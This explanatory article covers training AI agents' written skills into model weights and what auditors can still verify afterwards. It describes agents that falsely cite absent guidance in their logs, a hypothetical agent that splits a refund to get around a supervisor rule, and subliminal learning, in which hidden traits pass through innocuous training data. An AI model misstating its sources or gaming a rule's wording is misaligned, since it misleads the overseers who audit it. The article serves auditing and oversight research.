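# Keeping Auditable Records of Skills Trained into an Agent's Weights

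## What happens when a written skill is trained into an agent's weights?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools (a search engine, a code editor, a payment system) and reading the results before it chooses its next step. Companies often equip their agents with skills, which are written procedures for tasks such as reviewing code or filing an expense report. The agent reads the procedure in its prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and people can read, edit or delete the same text. During 2026, several research groups began training models to behave as these procedures direct and then removing the text from the prompt. Researchers call this skill internalization. It makes an agent cheaper to run, but it also makes the work of people accountable for the agent harder, because the text they used to consult no longer controls its behavior.

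### The skill document

A written skill is usually a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's tools, uses an expense-report skill as its example. The file opens with a short header with a name, a description of when to use the skill and optional details such as an author and a version number. The instructions follow in prose, and the folder may also contain scripts and reference files. An agent starts each run with only the skills' names and descriptions in its prompt, at about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one), and loads the full instructions when a task matches. Microsoft recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens.

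A hypothetical shop's customer-service agent works from a refund skill, a document with ten instructions. Each is testable, meaning that a person can tell from a record of the conversation whether the agent followed it. One instruction is to ask for the order number, and another is to send refunds above $200 to a supervisor. To raise the limit to $300, a manager changes one number, and the agent uses the new limit in its next conversation. Deleting the file removes the rule. A developer can see what the document contributes by running the agent on the same requests with and without it.

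### What training changes

The alternative is to put the procedure into the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its output for a given input. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program repeatedly compares those probabilities with the text the developers want, computes a score for the mismatch (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this training on a finished model, usually with a small set of examples chosen for some purpose. Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

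For agents, the raw material in both cases is the trajectory, the full record of one run. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) treats a trajectory as a list of messages, each with one of four roles: the system's standing instructions, the user's requests, the assistant's text and tool calls, and the tools' results. Developers also save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the weights at one moment.

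A developer can train a skill into an agent without changing the original weights, by freezing them and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the frozen model has a large table of numbers W, LoRA uses W + BA, and training adjusts only the two thin tables B and A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A at a width ("rank") of 16 hold 128,000 in total. *Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each skill, and one adapter has about 6 million numbers, or 24 megabytes, compared with 27 billion numbers in the base model.

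Nobody can open the adapter file and find the $200 limit in it. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can review a document like code and edit it in one line, whereas an adapter is "a block of numbers" that must be trained again to change one rule. The paper also tries to recover the document from the adapter, with mixed success. A shop can still detach its refund adapter and get the old model back, but if it trains the skill into the main weights, it can neither read the skill nor remove it. *LatentSkill* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier methods, which make skills hard to update, remove or combine one at a time.

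### Training on guided answers with the guide removed

Context distillation is the oldest way to train a written skill into a model's weights. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) gave an early general description of it. The method starts with two identical copies of a model. The teacher receives the instructions along with the task, and the student receives only the task. Training then adjusts the student until it gives the teacher's answers. Because the copies start out identical, any systematic difference between their answers comes from the instructions, and training moves that difference into the student's weights.

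Training a written skill into an agent's weights doesn't transfer all of it. In 2022, Snell and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks using Rouge-L, which scores overlap with reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with the instructions in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After the instructions were distilled into its weights, it scored 34.7 without them in the prompt, keeping roughly three quarters of the gain while reading about 11 times fewer tokens. The instructions were therefore a somewhat inaccurate description of the distilled model.

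Zhang and Qi apply the idea to SKILL.md files, and their pipeline is easy to follow with the refund skill substituted for theirs:

1. A language model reads the whole document and invents requests that would call for it, such as messages from customers who want their money back.
2. The model answers each request with the document in view.
3. Developers freeze the base model and train a new adapter on the pairs of request and answer. The document is absent, and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer.
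4. When a refund request comes in, the software attaches the refund adapter and leaves the document out of the prompt.

The test used 210 software-engineering tasks covering 21 skills. The model solved 59 with no skill, 54 with the full skill document in its prompt, and 65 with the matching adapter. Both differences from the no-skill result are small and could be due to chance, though the lower score with the document fits a common complaint among these researchers that long skill texts can hinder a model.

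The second step matters most for record-keeping, because the adapter learns from answers that cover only the situations in the invented requests. If none of the invented customers wanted more than $200 back, the adapter got no training on the supervisor rule, even though that rule is in the document the shop has on file as the adapter's source. Swadha and colleagues call such adapters behavioral, because the adapter never had to produce the document's own text. They distinguish these from recitation adapters, which developers train to print the document itself, and consider the behavioral kind the common one in practice.

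A later variant trains the student on its own answers instead of the teacher's. In ordinary distillation the student trains on text the teacher wrote, but once deployed it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the student write the answer without seeing the instructions. The teacher, which does see them, then assigns a probability to each token the student could have written at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In a test with prompts tuned for medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 68.4% correctly with no prompt and 72.2% with one. Without the prompt, it reached 75.2% after ordinary distillation and 76.7% after the newer method. Both distilled models were more accurate than the model reading the instructions.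 This makes auditing somewhat harder, because a distilled model can perform better or worse than the same model would with the document in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, start from real user sessions in which an agent had loaded a skill, rather than from invented requests. Such sessions are rare, which is why they want the skills in the weights. They remove the call that loaded the skill, the document it returned and any remarks the agent made about using it, but keep the actions that followed. The edited trajectory shows the agent competently carrying out the user's request with no sign that it loaded a skill. A mask restricts the loss to the assistant's tokens, so the model sees user messages and tool results as context but doesn't learn to write them.

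Training only on edited sessions made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less likely to use skills that stayed outside its weights. It called an external skill in 13.2% of the test cases that needed one, down from 50.0% before training. Mixing in one unedited session for every four edited ones raised the rate to 52.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the skill text from the training input. In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a strong model produce demonstrations guided by written skills, then trained small models on the same demonstrations with and without the skill text in the input. None of the small models saw a skill at test time. Leaving the text in worked better in all six settings, by 2.15 to 4.01 percentage points. Chen, Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model given the rules doesn't have to guess them from the actions. Leaving the text in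 also helps auditors, because it keeps the skill in the training data next to the behavior it produced.

### Reinforcement learning that takes the skill away

Distillation needs a model that already behaves well when it reads the written skill. Small models often don't, but reinforcement learning lets them improve through trial and error. However, a model that always has the skill in its prompt during training comes to depend on having it there.

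In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (April 2026) remove skill files from the prompt on a schedule during training. For ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away, they started with six files, then cut the limit to three for the middle stage of training and zero for the last. Every ten training steps, the program measures the model's success on matching tasks with and without the files, drops those that no longer help, and keeps the most helpful of the rest up to the limit. Files tend to become more useful early in training, as the model gets better at applying them, and then less useful as their content stops adding anything.

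A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks with no skills in its prompt, slightly more than the 86.3% it managed with them. When Lu and colleagues held the limit at six files throughout training, the model lost 13.3 points once the files were removed, which is good evidence that withdrawing files during training lets the model work without them. They also report using about 380 tokens per step, against 2,210 for a method that keeps its skills in the prompt. That figure deserves more caution because they render the agent's history as a compressed image, and a baseline with the same image compression and no skills also used 380 tokens.

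The reward in this method depends on finishing the task and keeping the context short, not on whether the model follows the skill files. An instruction that doesn't affect success can therefore fade without penalty. If the shop trained its agent this way and scored it on whether the right customer got the right amount, the agent might keep asking for order numbers, since it needs them to find the purchase. But it might stop involving supervisors, since the customer gets the same money either way.

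In *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, June 2026), no person writes the skills. Training has three phases. The model first practices with ordinary reinforcement learning until it has a stock of successful runs. It then summarizes those runs into short skills, each made of a condition (when the skill applies) and a strategy (what to do). These skills start as guesses, so the training program runs each task both with and without the retrieved skills and takes the difference in average reward as their usefulness. The program activates skills that keep helping and drops those that keep hurting.

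In the last phase, the same model is both teacher and student. It acts with a skill in its prompt, and training then raises the probability that it takes the same actions without the skill. An action is used for training only if the runs with skills beat the runs without them on that task and the action received more credit than average. The loss includes only the action's tokens, not the model's written reasoning. After training, He and colleagues discard the skill bank.

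On WebShop, a simulated online store, a 7-billion-parameter model at the end of the middle phase succeeded 80.5% of the time with its written skills and 71.9% without them. After the last phase, it reached 81.3% without them, so the transfer was essentially complete, at least on this benchmark. But the only written record of what the model absorbed was a set of notes it wrote itself, and the standard procedure discards them.

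### Compiling the document directly

All of these methods need a new training run for each new batch of skills. A compiler avoids this by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, to convert a skill document into a LoRA adapter in a single pass.

*LatentSkill* describes a compiler that turns written skills into adapters for a frozen model. Its developers trained it in two rounds. In the first, the compiler read about 171,000 public skill documents, and the model had to reproduce each document from the adapter alone, without seeing the text, or complete it when the compiler had seen only the beginning. In the second, the adapter had to make the model imitate a stronger agent's actions in 737 recorded trajectories. On familiar ALFWorld scenes, the model succeeded 74.3% of the time with compiled adapters, compared with 52.9% with the same skills as text,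 and the adapters cut the tokens it had to read by about 64% on average. The adapter's strength is adjustable, and setting it to zero restores the original model exactly.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, noticed that a model can reproduce a document well on average and still lose its important parts, because the details that govern how to apply a skill may take up very little of the text. The refund limit is a single figure among hundreds of words, so getting it wrong would barely change a loss averaged over the whole document. They therefore gave extra weight to code, procedural steps and behavioral instructions, then added two stages of training on recorded uses of the skills. On SkillEval, a test of skill use in agent tasks, the compiled skills beat the written ones by 6.41, 0.04 and 2.16 points on three base models, so one of the three showed almost no gain.

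Researchers have also tried blending each successful new skill adapter into one running average that the model carries from task to task. This is attractive for continual learning but about the worst case for record-keeping, because a blended adapter has no single source document.

### Why developers bother

Nearly all of these papers discuss the computation used by keeping a skill in the prompt. An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and it rereads the skill at each one. Zhang and Qi grant that text is "convenient and auditable" but still give this rereading as the main reason to replace it. Ye and colleagues add that keeping long instructions in the prompt slows every answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that openly available models follow long, complicated skills poorly, and Lu and colleagues argue that software which picks skills automatically will sometimes pick the wrong ones. Lu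 and colleagues also object in principle that a model following a skill in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them".

*LatentSkill* describes one advantage of training a skill into an agent's weights as removing its readable text from the prompt, where it might reveal a company's proprietary procedures. But this also hides the procedures from inspectors, unless the company keeps the document elsewhere.

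### What an auditor can ask, and of which record

Suppose the shop has trained its refund skill into the agent and taken the document out of the prompt. A few months later somebody has to account for the agent's conduct. It might be the shop's own compliance officer, a business customer or a regulator. That person may ask:

- What was the model trained on?
- What was it meant to learn?
- What does it do now?
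- What caused a given behavior, say a $450 refund that no supervisor saw?

Three kinds of record may survive the training. The skill document describes what the model was meant to learn. In the shop's case it contains the ten instructions and, if somebody filled in the header, an author and a version number. Archived trajectories show in full, conversation by conversation, what the model was trained on. The provenance log records which data, code, settings and earlier checkpoints produced a given checkpoint. It connects a particular set of weights to a particular set of trajectories, which the trajectories can't do by themselves. Chen and colleagues' system routinely keeps links of this kind, so the agent that runs the training can trace any student's test results back to the checkpoint, its training set and the skills behind the demonstrations.

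None of these three records is meant to show what the model does now. They all date from training or earlier, and the weights can change afterwards while the files stay the same. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) saw performance on earlier skills fall to zero within ten steps of further training on new ones. Testing the agent with large refunds is the way to find out whether it still sends them to a supervisor.

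There is also no separate record of which training inputs caused a particular action. A complete log for the refund agent might list thousands of trajectories, two adapters and an earlier checkpoint from another supplier, all of which went into the model, but it would not identify which of them led to the $450 payment.

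## Does the skill document still describe the trained model?

While the refund document is in the agent's prompt, it works as an instruction, because the model reads it on every run and editing the text changes what the agent does. The document also records what the shop wanted when it was written. Most readers also take it as a description of the agent's behavior, so a compliance officer who finds the supervisor rule in it will normally conclude that the agent sends large refunds to a supervisor.

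Once the shop has trained the skill into the weights and stopped loading the file, the file no longer instructs the agent. It remains a good record of the training as long as the shop keeps the exact version it trained from. If the manager raises the limit to $300 in the only copy, the shop loses that record, and the agent goes on using whatever limit it learned. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether the file accurately describes the skill in its weights.

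Even before training, a skill document can be a poor description of what an agent does. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 11 public skills for work where following the procedure is part of getting the job right. One of them, for health data, requires the agent to check that a suitable contract exists before it sends patient information to an outside company. GPT-5 drafted a list of each skill's requirements, experts corrected the list, and GPT-5 then graded the agents' runs against it. With the SKILL.md file in the prompt, four different models met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the applicable requirements on average. The requirements were achievable, since the same models met 96.4% to 100% of them when the researchers converted the skills into programs that force the steps to run in order.

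### Conformance and its baseline

Conformance is the share of a skill document's testable instructions that the model follows when the document is not in its prompt. To measure it, the shop writes requests that test each instruction, runs the trained agent on them, and has a person or another model grade the results. The choice of requests matters because a hundred $30 refunds would not test whether the agent follows the $200 rule.

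Suppose the trained agent follows 7 of the 10 instructions, a conformance of 70%. That figure doesn't show how much the training accomplished, because a model follows some instructions without ever having seen them. Almost any customer-service agent asks for the order number. The shop therefore needs two more measurements on the same requests: the untrained model without the document, which follows 4, and the untrained model with the document in its prompt, which follows 9. The share of the document's effect that training kept is then

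(trained − untrained) / (with document − untrained) = (7 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 60%.

The 70% measures how well the file describes the trained model, while the 60% measures how much of the file training transferred. If the untrained model had already followed the same 7 instructions, conformance would still be 70%, but training would have added nothing.

The ratio has weaknesses. It can exceed 100%, since a distilled model sometimes does better than the same model reading the instructions. It is also unreliable when the document barely changes behavior. If the model follows 4 instructions without the file and 5 with it, a single misgraded instruction can move the ratio from 0% to 100%.

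A count also doesn't show which instructions failed. The shop's agent would follow 7 of 10 instructions if it broke the supervisor rule and two rules about tone, or if it broke three rules about tone. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a method for testing models against any written rulebook, gives rules worded with "must" or "shall" a weight of 5 and rules worded with "should" a weight of 1.5. If the supervisor rule and one other instruction are musts and the rest, including the tone rules, are shoulds, the agent scores 64% in the first case and 80% in the second. The weights are a judgment call, so it's safer to keep the result for each instruction and publish it alongside any total.

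Rhodes and Singer also write four test requests per rule: a plain one, one inside a longer scenario, a borderline case, and one that puts the model under pressure to break the rule. For the refund agent, the borderline case would be a refund of $201, and the pressured request would come from a furious customer who insists that no supervisor is necessary. GPT-4o's weighted score was 21 points lower on the pressured requests than on the plain ones, while the scores of two Claude models did not fall.

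Some text can't be tested this way. A panel of three models judged that only 68% of the rules extracted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications were ones an assistant could obey or break in a single response. Other rules are testable but vague, so *SkillAxe* (2026), a method for improving skill documents, scores the precision of each rule separately from the agent's adherence to it. An agent has failed if it picks a different color from the exact code in a rule, but if the rule is "use yellow", it may pick the wrong shade because the rule is vague. The shop would want to make the same distinction between its $200 limit and an instruction like "be generous with loyal customers".

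Researchers who train skills into weights mostly measure whether the agent completes its tasks, rather than whether it follows the skill document. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) define the internalization gap as the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without it, and take a gap near zero as a sign that the model has absorbed the skill. But the gap is also near zero if the skill never helped, or if the model reaches the same result by another path. For example, an agent that pays the right amount to the right customer would have no gap even if it never involved a supervisor.

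### Instructions that never reach the weights

Training can leave out part of a skill document. He et al., for example, train only on actions, and only where the skill raised the reward. If the shop used this method, the model might never be trained on the supervisor rule, because following it doesn't increase the agent's reward. An instruction to consider whether a customer has already had several refunds this year involves no tool call of its own, so it could affect the weights only through its influence on later actions.

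The way a skill is presented during training also matters. In *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 872 mathematics problems. Their skills are short cards, each with a principle, the conditions for using it and some common mistakes. The first method was reinforcement learning without the cards. In the second, the model had the cards in its prompt during training but not during the test. In the third, the model answered without a card, and a teacher with the same weights and a card in its prompt scored every token of the answer.

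Two other groups tested comparable routes on the household game ALFWorld: Lin and colleagues, and Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. The table shows the percentage of problems or tasks each model solved with no skill in its prompt at test time.

| Route | Mathematics, 1.7B model (Jiang and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 4B model (Liu, He and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 7B model (Lin and colleagues) |
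|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.43 | 39.42 | 14.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no skill at any point | 45.52 | 91.97 | 77.6 |
| Skill in the model's prompt, then withdrawn | 46.60 | 81.02 | 85.9 |
| Only the teacher sees the skill | 50.37 | 88.32 | 85.1 |

Keeping the skill on the teacher's side was clearly best for mathematics. On ALFWorld the ranking differs between the two studies, and the most successful model in the 4B column, at 91.97%, was never exposed to a skill. High success therefore isn't good evidence that a document is in the weights. An auditor who saw only that score could easily credit it to a skill file that wasn't used in training.

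Jiang and colleagues ran two controls. When they gave the teacher a card from a different problem, the model still scored 48.83, keeping 3.31 of the 4.85 points that the method gained over plain reinforcement learning. With no card in the teacher's prompt, it scored 48.01. So only about a third of the gain depended on having the right card, and the rest came from the training procedure or from having any card. Their program also turned the teacher on only for the 61.2% of problems where the card seemed to help the original model, so the model had little or no chance to learn from many of the cards. Jiang and colleagues write that a claim of complete assimilation would need direct tests of the model's parameters or behavior.

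Plain imitation of skill-guided runs also gives mixed results. Chen and colleagues got better students by leaving the skill text in the training input, while Liu, He and colleagues got better ones by removing it. Removal improved their scores by 3.8 to 8.0 points when they trained all the weights and by 11.0 to 28.8 points when they trained an adapter. The training data may explain some of this disagreement. Chen and colleagues' training sets could include runs made without any skill, so their students may have had some practice working without one. In Liu, He and colleagues' study, every example in the "skill kept" condition contained the skill, and the students were then tested without it. Removing the text also has a side effect that is bad for auditors.

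### Citing a document that isn't there

Liu, He and colleagues found that models trained this way pick up a habit of citing the missing skill. They call it context misalignment when an agent refers to a source of guidance that appears nowhere in its prompt or in the run so far. For example, "I should open the container" is an ordinary plan, but "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" is context misalignment if nobody provided a guide. A wrong action alone doesn't count.

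A model with a skill in its prompt often mentions the skill in its reasoning. When developers delete the skill from the prompts of the recorded runs, these mentions stay in the training data, so the model learns to mention a skill that is no longer in its prompt.

The study tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the agent works out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, read every run twice to look for references to guidance that was absent, and a third time if the first two readings disagreed. Human checkers agreed with 255 of a sample of 260 flagged passages. GPT-6.1 Sol then reread 1,245 runs that Kimi had cleared, and the human checkers confirmed only five misses.

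Between 18.3% and 75.4% of the successful training runs contained at least one reference that had no source once the skill was removed. After fine-tuning, the models cited the absent skill in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs, compared with at most 1.5% before training. When the researchers trained an adapter instead of all the weights, the highest rate rose to 79.8%, on WebShop.

These rates use a fairly broad definition that also counts cases where the agent invoked a strategy by a name only the skill could have supplied, such as "Destination First Policy". Counting only explicit claims, such as a statement that the instructions require something, lowers the range to between 2.8% and 34.75%, which is still a lot of false citations for an agent whose logs somebody has to read.

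Liu, He and colleagues tried to prevent references to the skill by telling the model not to mention it while generating training runs on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks. The share of runs referring to text that would be missing from the training input instead rose from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some of the new references were to the ban itself. The model wrote that its instructions told it not to mention the skill, but the researchers removed both the skill and the ban from the training input.

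Finding the offending sentences afterwards worked. A copy of the original model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the skill in the prompt and once without. A sentence that cites the skill should be much more likely when the skill is in the prompt, but so are good plans that the skill recommends. The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence, which reflects what the sentence is about. A simple classifier, trained on sentences that Kimi labeled, combines these signals.

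The researchers then masked the flagged sentences. The masked text stays in place, so the model's later steps still follow from it, but it is excluded from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write it. Masking cut context misalignment in the trained models by 72.5% to 94.6%, with no significant change in task success. For the 4B model on WebShop, the rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. It was 49.4% when the same number of randomly chosen sentences were masked instead, so the improvement depended on which sentences were masked. For the 4B models, the masked text was at most 1.21% of what the model would otherwise have learned to write.

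Later training is unlikely to remove the habit from an agent already trained the ordinary way. After 60 more rounds of reinforcement learning on task success, models with the habit still showed it at 69% to 86% of their earlier rate. Searching the logs for words like "skill", "guide" or "instruction" doesn't help much, because about 3% of the sentences flagged this way in WebShop runs were real cases. These results come from one training run per configuration, but the pattern holds across three benchmarks and two model sizes.

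### What this does to an auditor

Suppose the $450 refund is under review, and the agent's log contains the sentence "According to the refund policy, this amount does not need a supervisor." If the skill is internalized, that sentence doesn't establish that the agent had the policy in front of it, that the policy was current, or that it allowed the payment, though an auditor would reasonably infer all three. The agent had no document to consult. If it learned from an older version, it may be citing a limit that the shop has since changed. Because the model learned to write sentences like this one, the permission might also have no basis in any version of the file.

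Liu, He and colleagues point out that overseers use an agent's stated reasons and sources to check its behavior, so an agent that misstates them is harder to audit. They add that a model that recalls rules missing from its visible instructions may keep acting on them even when those instructions ask for something else. So pasting the shop's new $300 policy into the prompt might not fully replace the old one.

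Asking the agent to list its rules is no substitute for keeping the skill document. *Route to Remember* (2026) covers a related problem, agents that store memories in their weights instead of in text. An agent with a text memory can look up a field, find nothing and report that. The model with memories in its weights invented specific salaries and body weights that were never in the data, and its answers to the same question changed over time. The paper concludes that "Absence is not inspectable in weights." Similarly, an agent reading a refund document can find that it has no rule about gift cards, while an agent working from its weights may supply a plausible rule.

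Archiving each run's complete prompt is the practical defense against false citations, because auditors can then check whether the agent had a document to cite. Masking removes most false citations, but it doesn't show where the agent's behavior came from. False citations give some evidence of that origin, since an agent that keeps mentioning an absent skill probably learned from runs in which the skill was present.

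### How well do published specifications describe models?

Outsiders won't test the shop's refund document, but they can test the much longer documents that AI companies publish about their own models. OpenAI presents its Model Spec as a framework for how it wants its models to behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured for OpenAI how well its models follow the spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses, and GPT-5 Thinking graded each response. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

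Those figures may be generous, because the test conversations are everyday requests and not attempts to make a model misbehave. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores don't weight clauses by importance or by how often the situations arise. Part of the improvement is also an artifact, because OpenAI has revised the Spec since it trained the older models. *SpecEval* (2025) had earlier tested several companies' models against each company's own published guidelines and found a gap of nearly 20% between the most and least consistent providers.

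None of this separates the effect of the document from what a model would do anyway, but Rhodes and Singer provide a baseline for that. They tested GPT-4o and two Claude models on both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and also tested three models from companies that had written neither. The Claude models scored 12 to 13 points higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, but the three unrelated models also scored 8 to 12 points higher on it, so most of the difference is that Anthropic's document is easier to comply with. After subtracting the unrelated models' average, the advantage on the developer's own document was 3.8 and 2.5 points for the Claude models and −2.7 for GPT-4o. None of these three differences is distinguishable from zero.

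The models still differed sharply in absolute compliance. On the firmest rules in their own companies' documents, GPT-4o broke the rule in 58 of 160 tests, Claude Haiku in none of 88, and Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87. This comparison somewhat favors the Claude models, since they failed about 19% of the time on the firm rules in OpenAI's document. On a subset of tests, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5% depending on which of three models graded it, though all three graders put it far above the Claude models. Rhodes and Singer also note that turning a passage into a test rule sometimes removes its qualifiers, which makes violations look more common than they are.

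The version of the Model Spec in these tests dates from December 2025, sixteen months after the GPT-4o snapshot, so it can't be a record of what OpenAI intended while training that model, only a later description. Rhodes and Singer therefore also ran GPT-5.5, released four months after the document, on half of the test requests. It broke 31.7% of the firm rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which OpenAI's document was never meant to govern, broke 22.0% and 23.2%.

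## What do archived training trajectories preserve?

A trajectory shows what an agent did on one occasion, which the rules in a skill document can't show. If the shop kept the conversations it trained its refund agent on, a compliance officer can search them for refunds above $200 and check whether the agent brought in a supervisor. The search might turn up forty such refunds, ten of them without a supervisor, or no refunds above $200 at all. Either result would help explain the $450 refund, and the officer couldn't learn it from the skill document.

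Trajectories also contain habits that nobody wrote down. Suppose a stronger model produced the shop's training conversations while reading the refund document, and sometimes paid a $300 refund as two payments of $150. Splitting the payment satisfies the wording of the rule, and training would teach the shop's agent to do the same. The habit doesn't appear in the ten instructions, but it is visible in the payment calls of the archived conversations.

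This only works if the archive holds the version of those conversations used in training. Developers usually select and edit trajectories before training on them, and the final files can be very different from the originals.

### From three million trajectories to ten thousand

Liu and colleagues built the SkillCore pipeline on real user sessions and counted what was left after each stage.

| Stage | Trajectories left | What a trajectory needed to get there |
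|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,352,057 | A real user session |
| Used a skill | 108,514 | A skill that loaded successfully, followed by at least one agent action |
| Selected for annotation and editing | 44,960 | A place in a sample that covers many different skills |
| Edited and validated | 10,037 | High quality, a reusable skill, and an edit that passed two rounds of checks |

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, did most of the judging and editing. It scored each trajectory's quality and each skill's reusability from 1 to 5. A trajectory went on to editing if its quality score was at least 4, it ended properly, the agent didn't get stuck repeating an error, the user expressed no dissatisfaction, and the agent had applied a skill with a reusability score of at least 4. Claude marked skill text that was separate from the agent's own words, and a program deleted it. If the two were mixed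 together, Claude rewrote that part of the conversation. A program checked that the remaining tool calls still matched their results, and Claude reviewed whether the edited session still made sense. A length limit of 65,536 tokens removed some of the 10,037 trajectories before training.

From an archive of only the final set, a reader couldn't tell which steps a skill had prescribed and which the agent had chosen. Some sentences would be Claude's but not labeled as such. The failed and abandoned sessions would also be missing, so the reader couldn't tell how often the same skills had led to bad results.

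The models also learned from what the edited data left out. The drop in calls to external skills that Liu and colleagues saw in their 8-billion-parameter model was even steeper in a 72-billion-parameter model, which went from calling a skill in 65.4% of the cases that needed one to 7.0%. Mixing in unedited sessions restored the larger model's rate too, to 65.8%. On the few occasions when the larger model called a skill after training on edited data alone, it chose the right one every time, so it had lost the habit of loading skills rather than the ability to choose between them. No document contained an instruction to stop loading skills. The drop came from the difference between the raw and edited sessions, which somebody who has only the edited ones can't see.

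The archive is also not a complete list of what the model got better at. Liu and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on tasks involving 120 skills absent from the final training set. Claude rated its work above the original model's in 82.2% of comparisons, about the same as the 82.8% for the whole test.

### What a usable archive contains

Someone who wants to work with the trajectories a year later needs at least these things:

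- Every version of each trajectory, from the raw session to the exact tokens used in training, with a note of who or what made each edit. The last step matters because training software may shorten long inputs. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues cut the beginning off every added trajectory that exceeded the length limit, and the beginning is usually where the user's request is.
- The loss mask, which marks the tokens the model learned to write. A false citation of the refund policy can sit harmlessly in a training conversation if the mask excluded it.
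- The exact text of the agent's prompt, including the skill. If the manager raised the limit to $300 while the shop was still collecting conversations, some will follow the old rule and some the new one.
- The rewards, for reinforcement learning, including those of other attempts at the same task. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt with the others in its group. A score of 0.6 makes a behavior more likely if the group averaged 0.4 and less likely if it averaged 0.8. Without the scores, an auditor who finds an unsupervised $450 refund in the archive can't tell whether training encouraged or discouraged it.
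- The sampling settings, above all the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Nobody can generate comparable data without them.
- The order in which training used the trajectories, the number of passes, and some checkpoints along the way. Qiu and colleagues saw earlier skills collapse within ten steps of training on new ones, so the same trajectories in another order can produce a different agent.

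### Lessons that a reader can't see

Even with all of this, a careful reader may not be able to tell what the data teach. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect they called subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model gets a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its prompt) that says it loves a certain animal, and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student, a fresh copy of the same model without the animal prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Researchers then ask the student what its favorite animal is.

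The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the study mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, the student did so in up to 50.4% of its answers under its default system prompt, and in up to 97.9% when it was trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. A person reading the training numbers would not find any mention of wolves.

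This experiment is context distillation with numbers in place of useful answers, so it closely resembles the usual way of training a skill into weights. If the teacher's prompt for the shop's training conversations also told it to promote the shop's own brand, the agent might pick up some of that tendency from refund conversations that never mention a brand.

Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it only at certain adapter sizes. Under the default prompt, students named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, most often at rank 32, and 10.3% of the time at rank 512. None of the animal preferences they tested transferred when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers removed the system prompt used in its training, so an auditor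 who tests an agent under a different prompt could miss the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's prompt acts much like a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar direction. Different models represent the same concepts differently, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one model to another. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of updating weights.

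*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions to all of these limits. Transfer occurred in a 160-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent and full training. It also occurred between models with different starting weights, data and architectures, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Training on a teacher's text is therefore probably riskiest when it trains a small adapter on a copy of the teacher's own model, which is how Zhang and Qi trained their skills.

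### Agents that learn to delete

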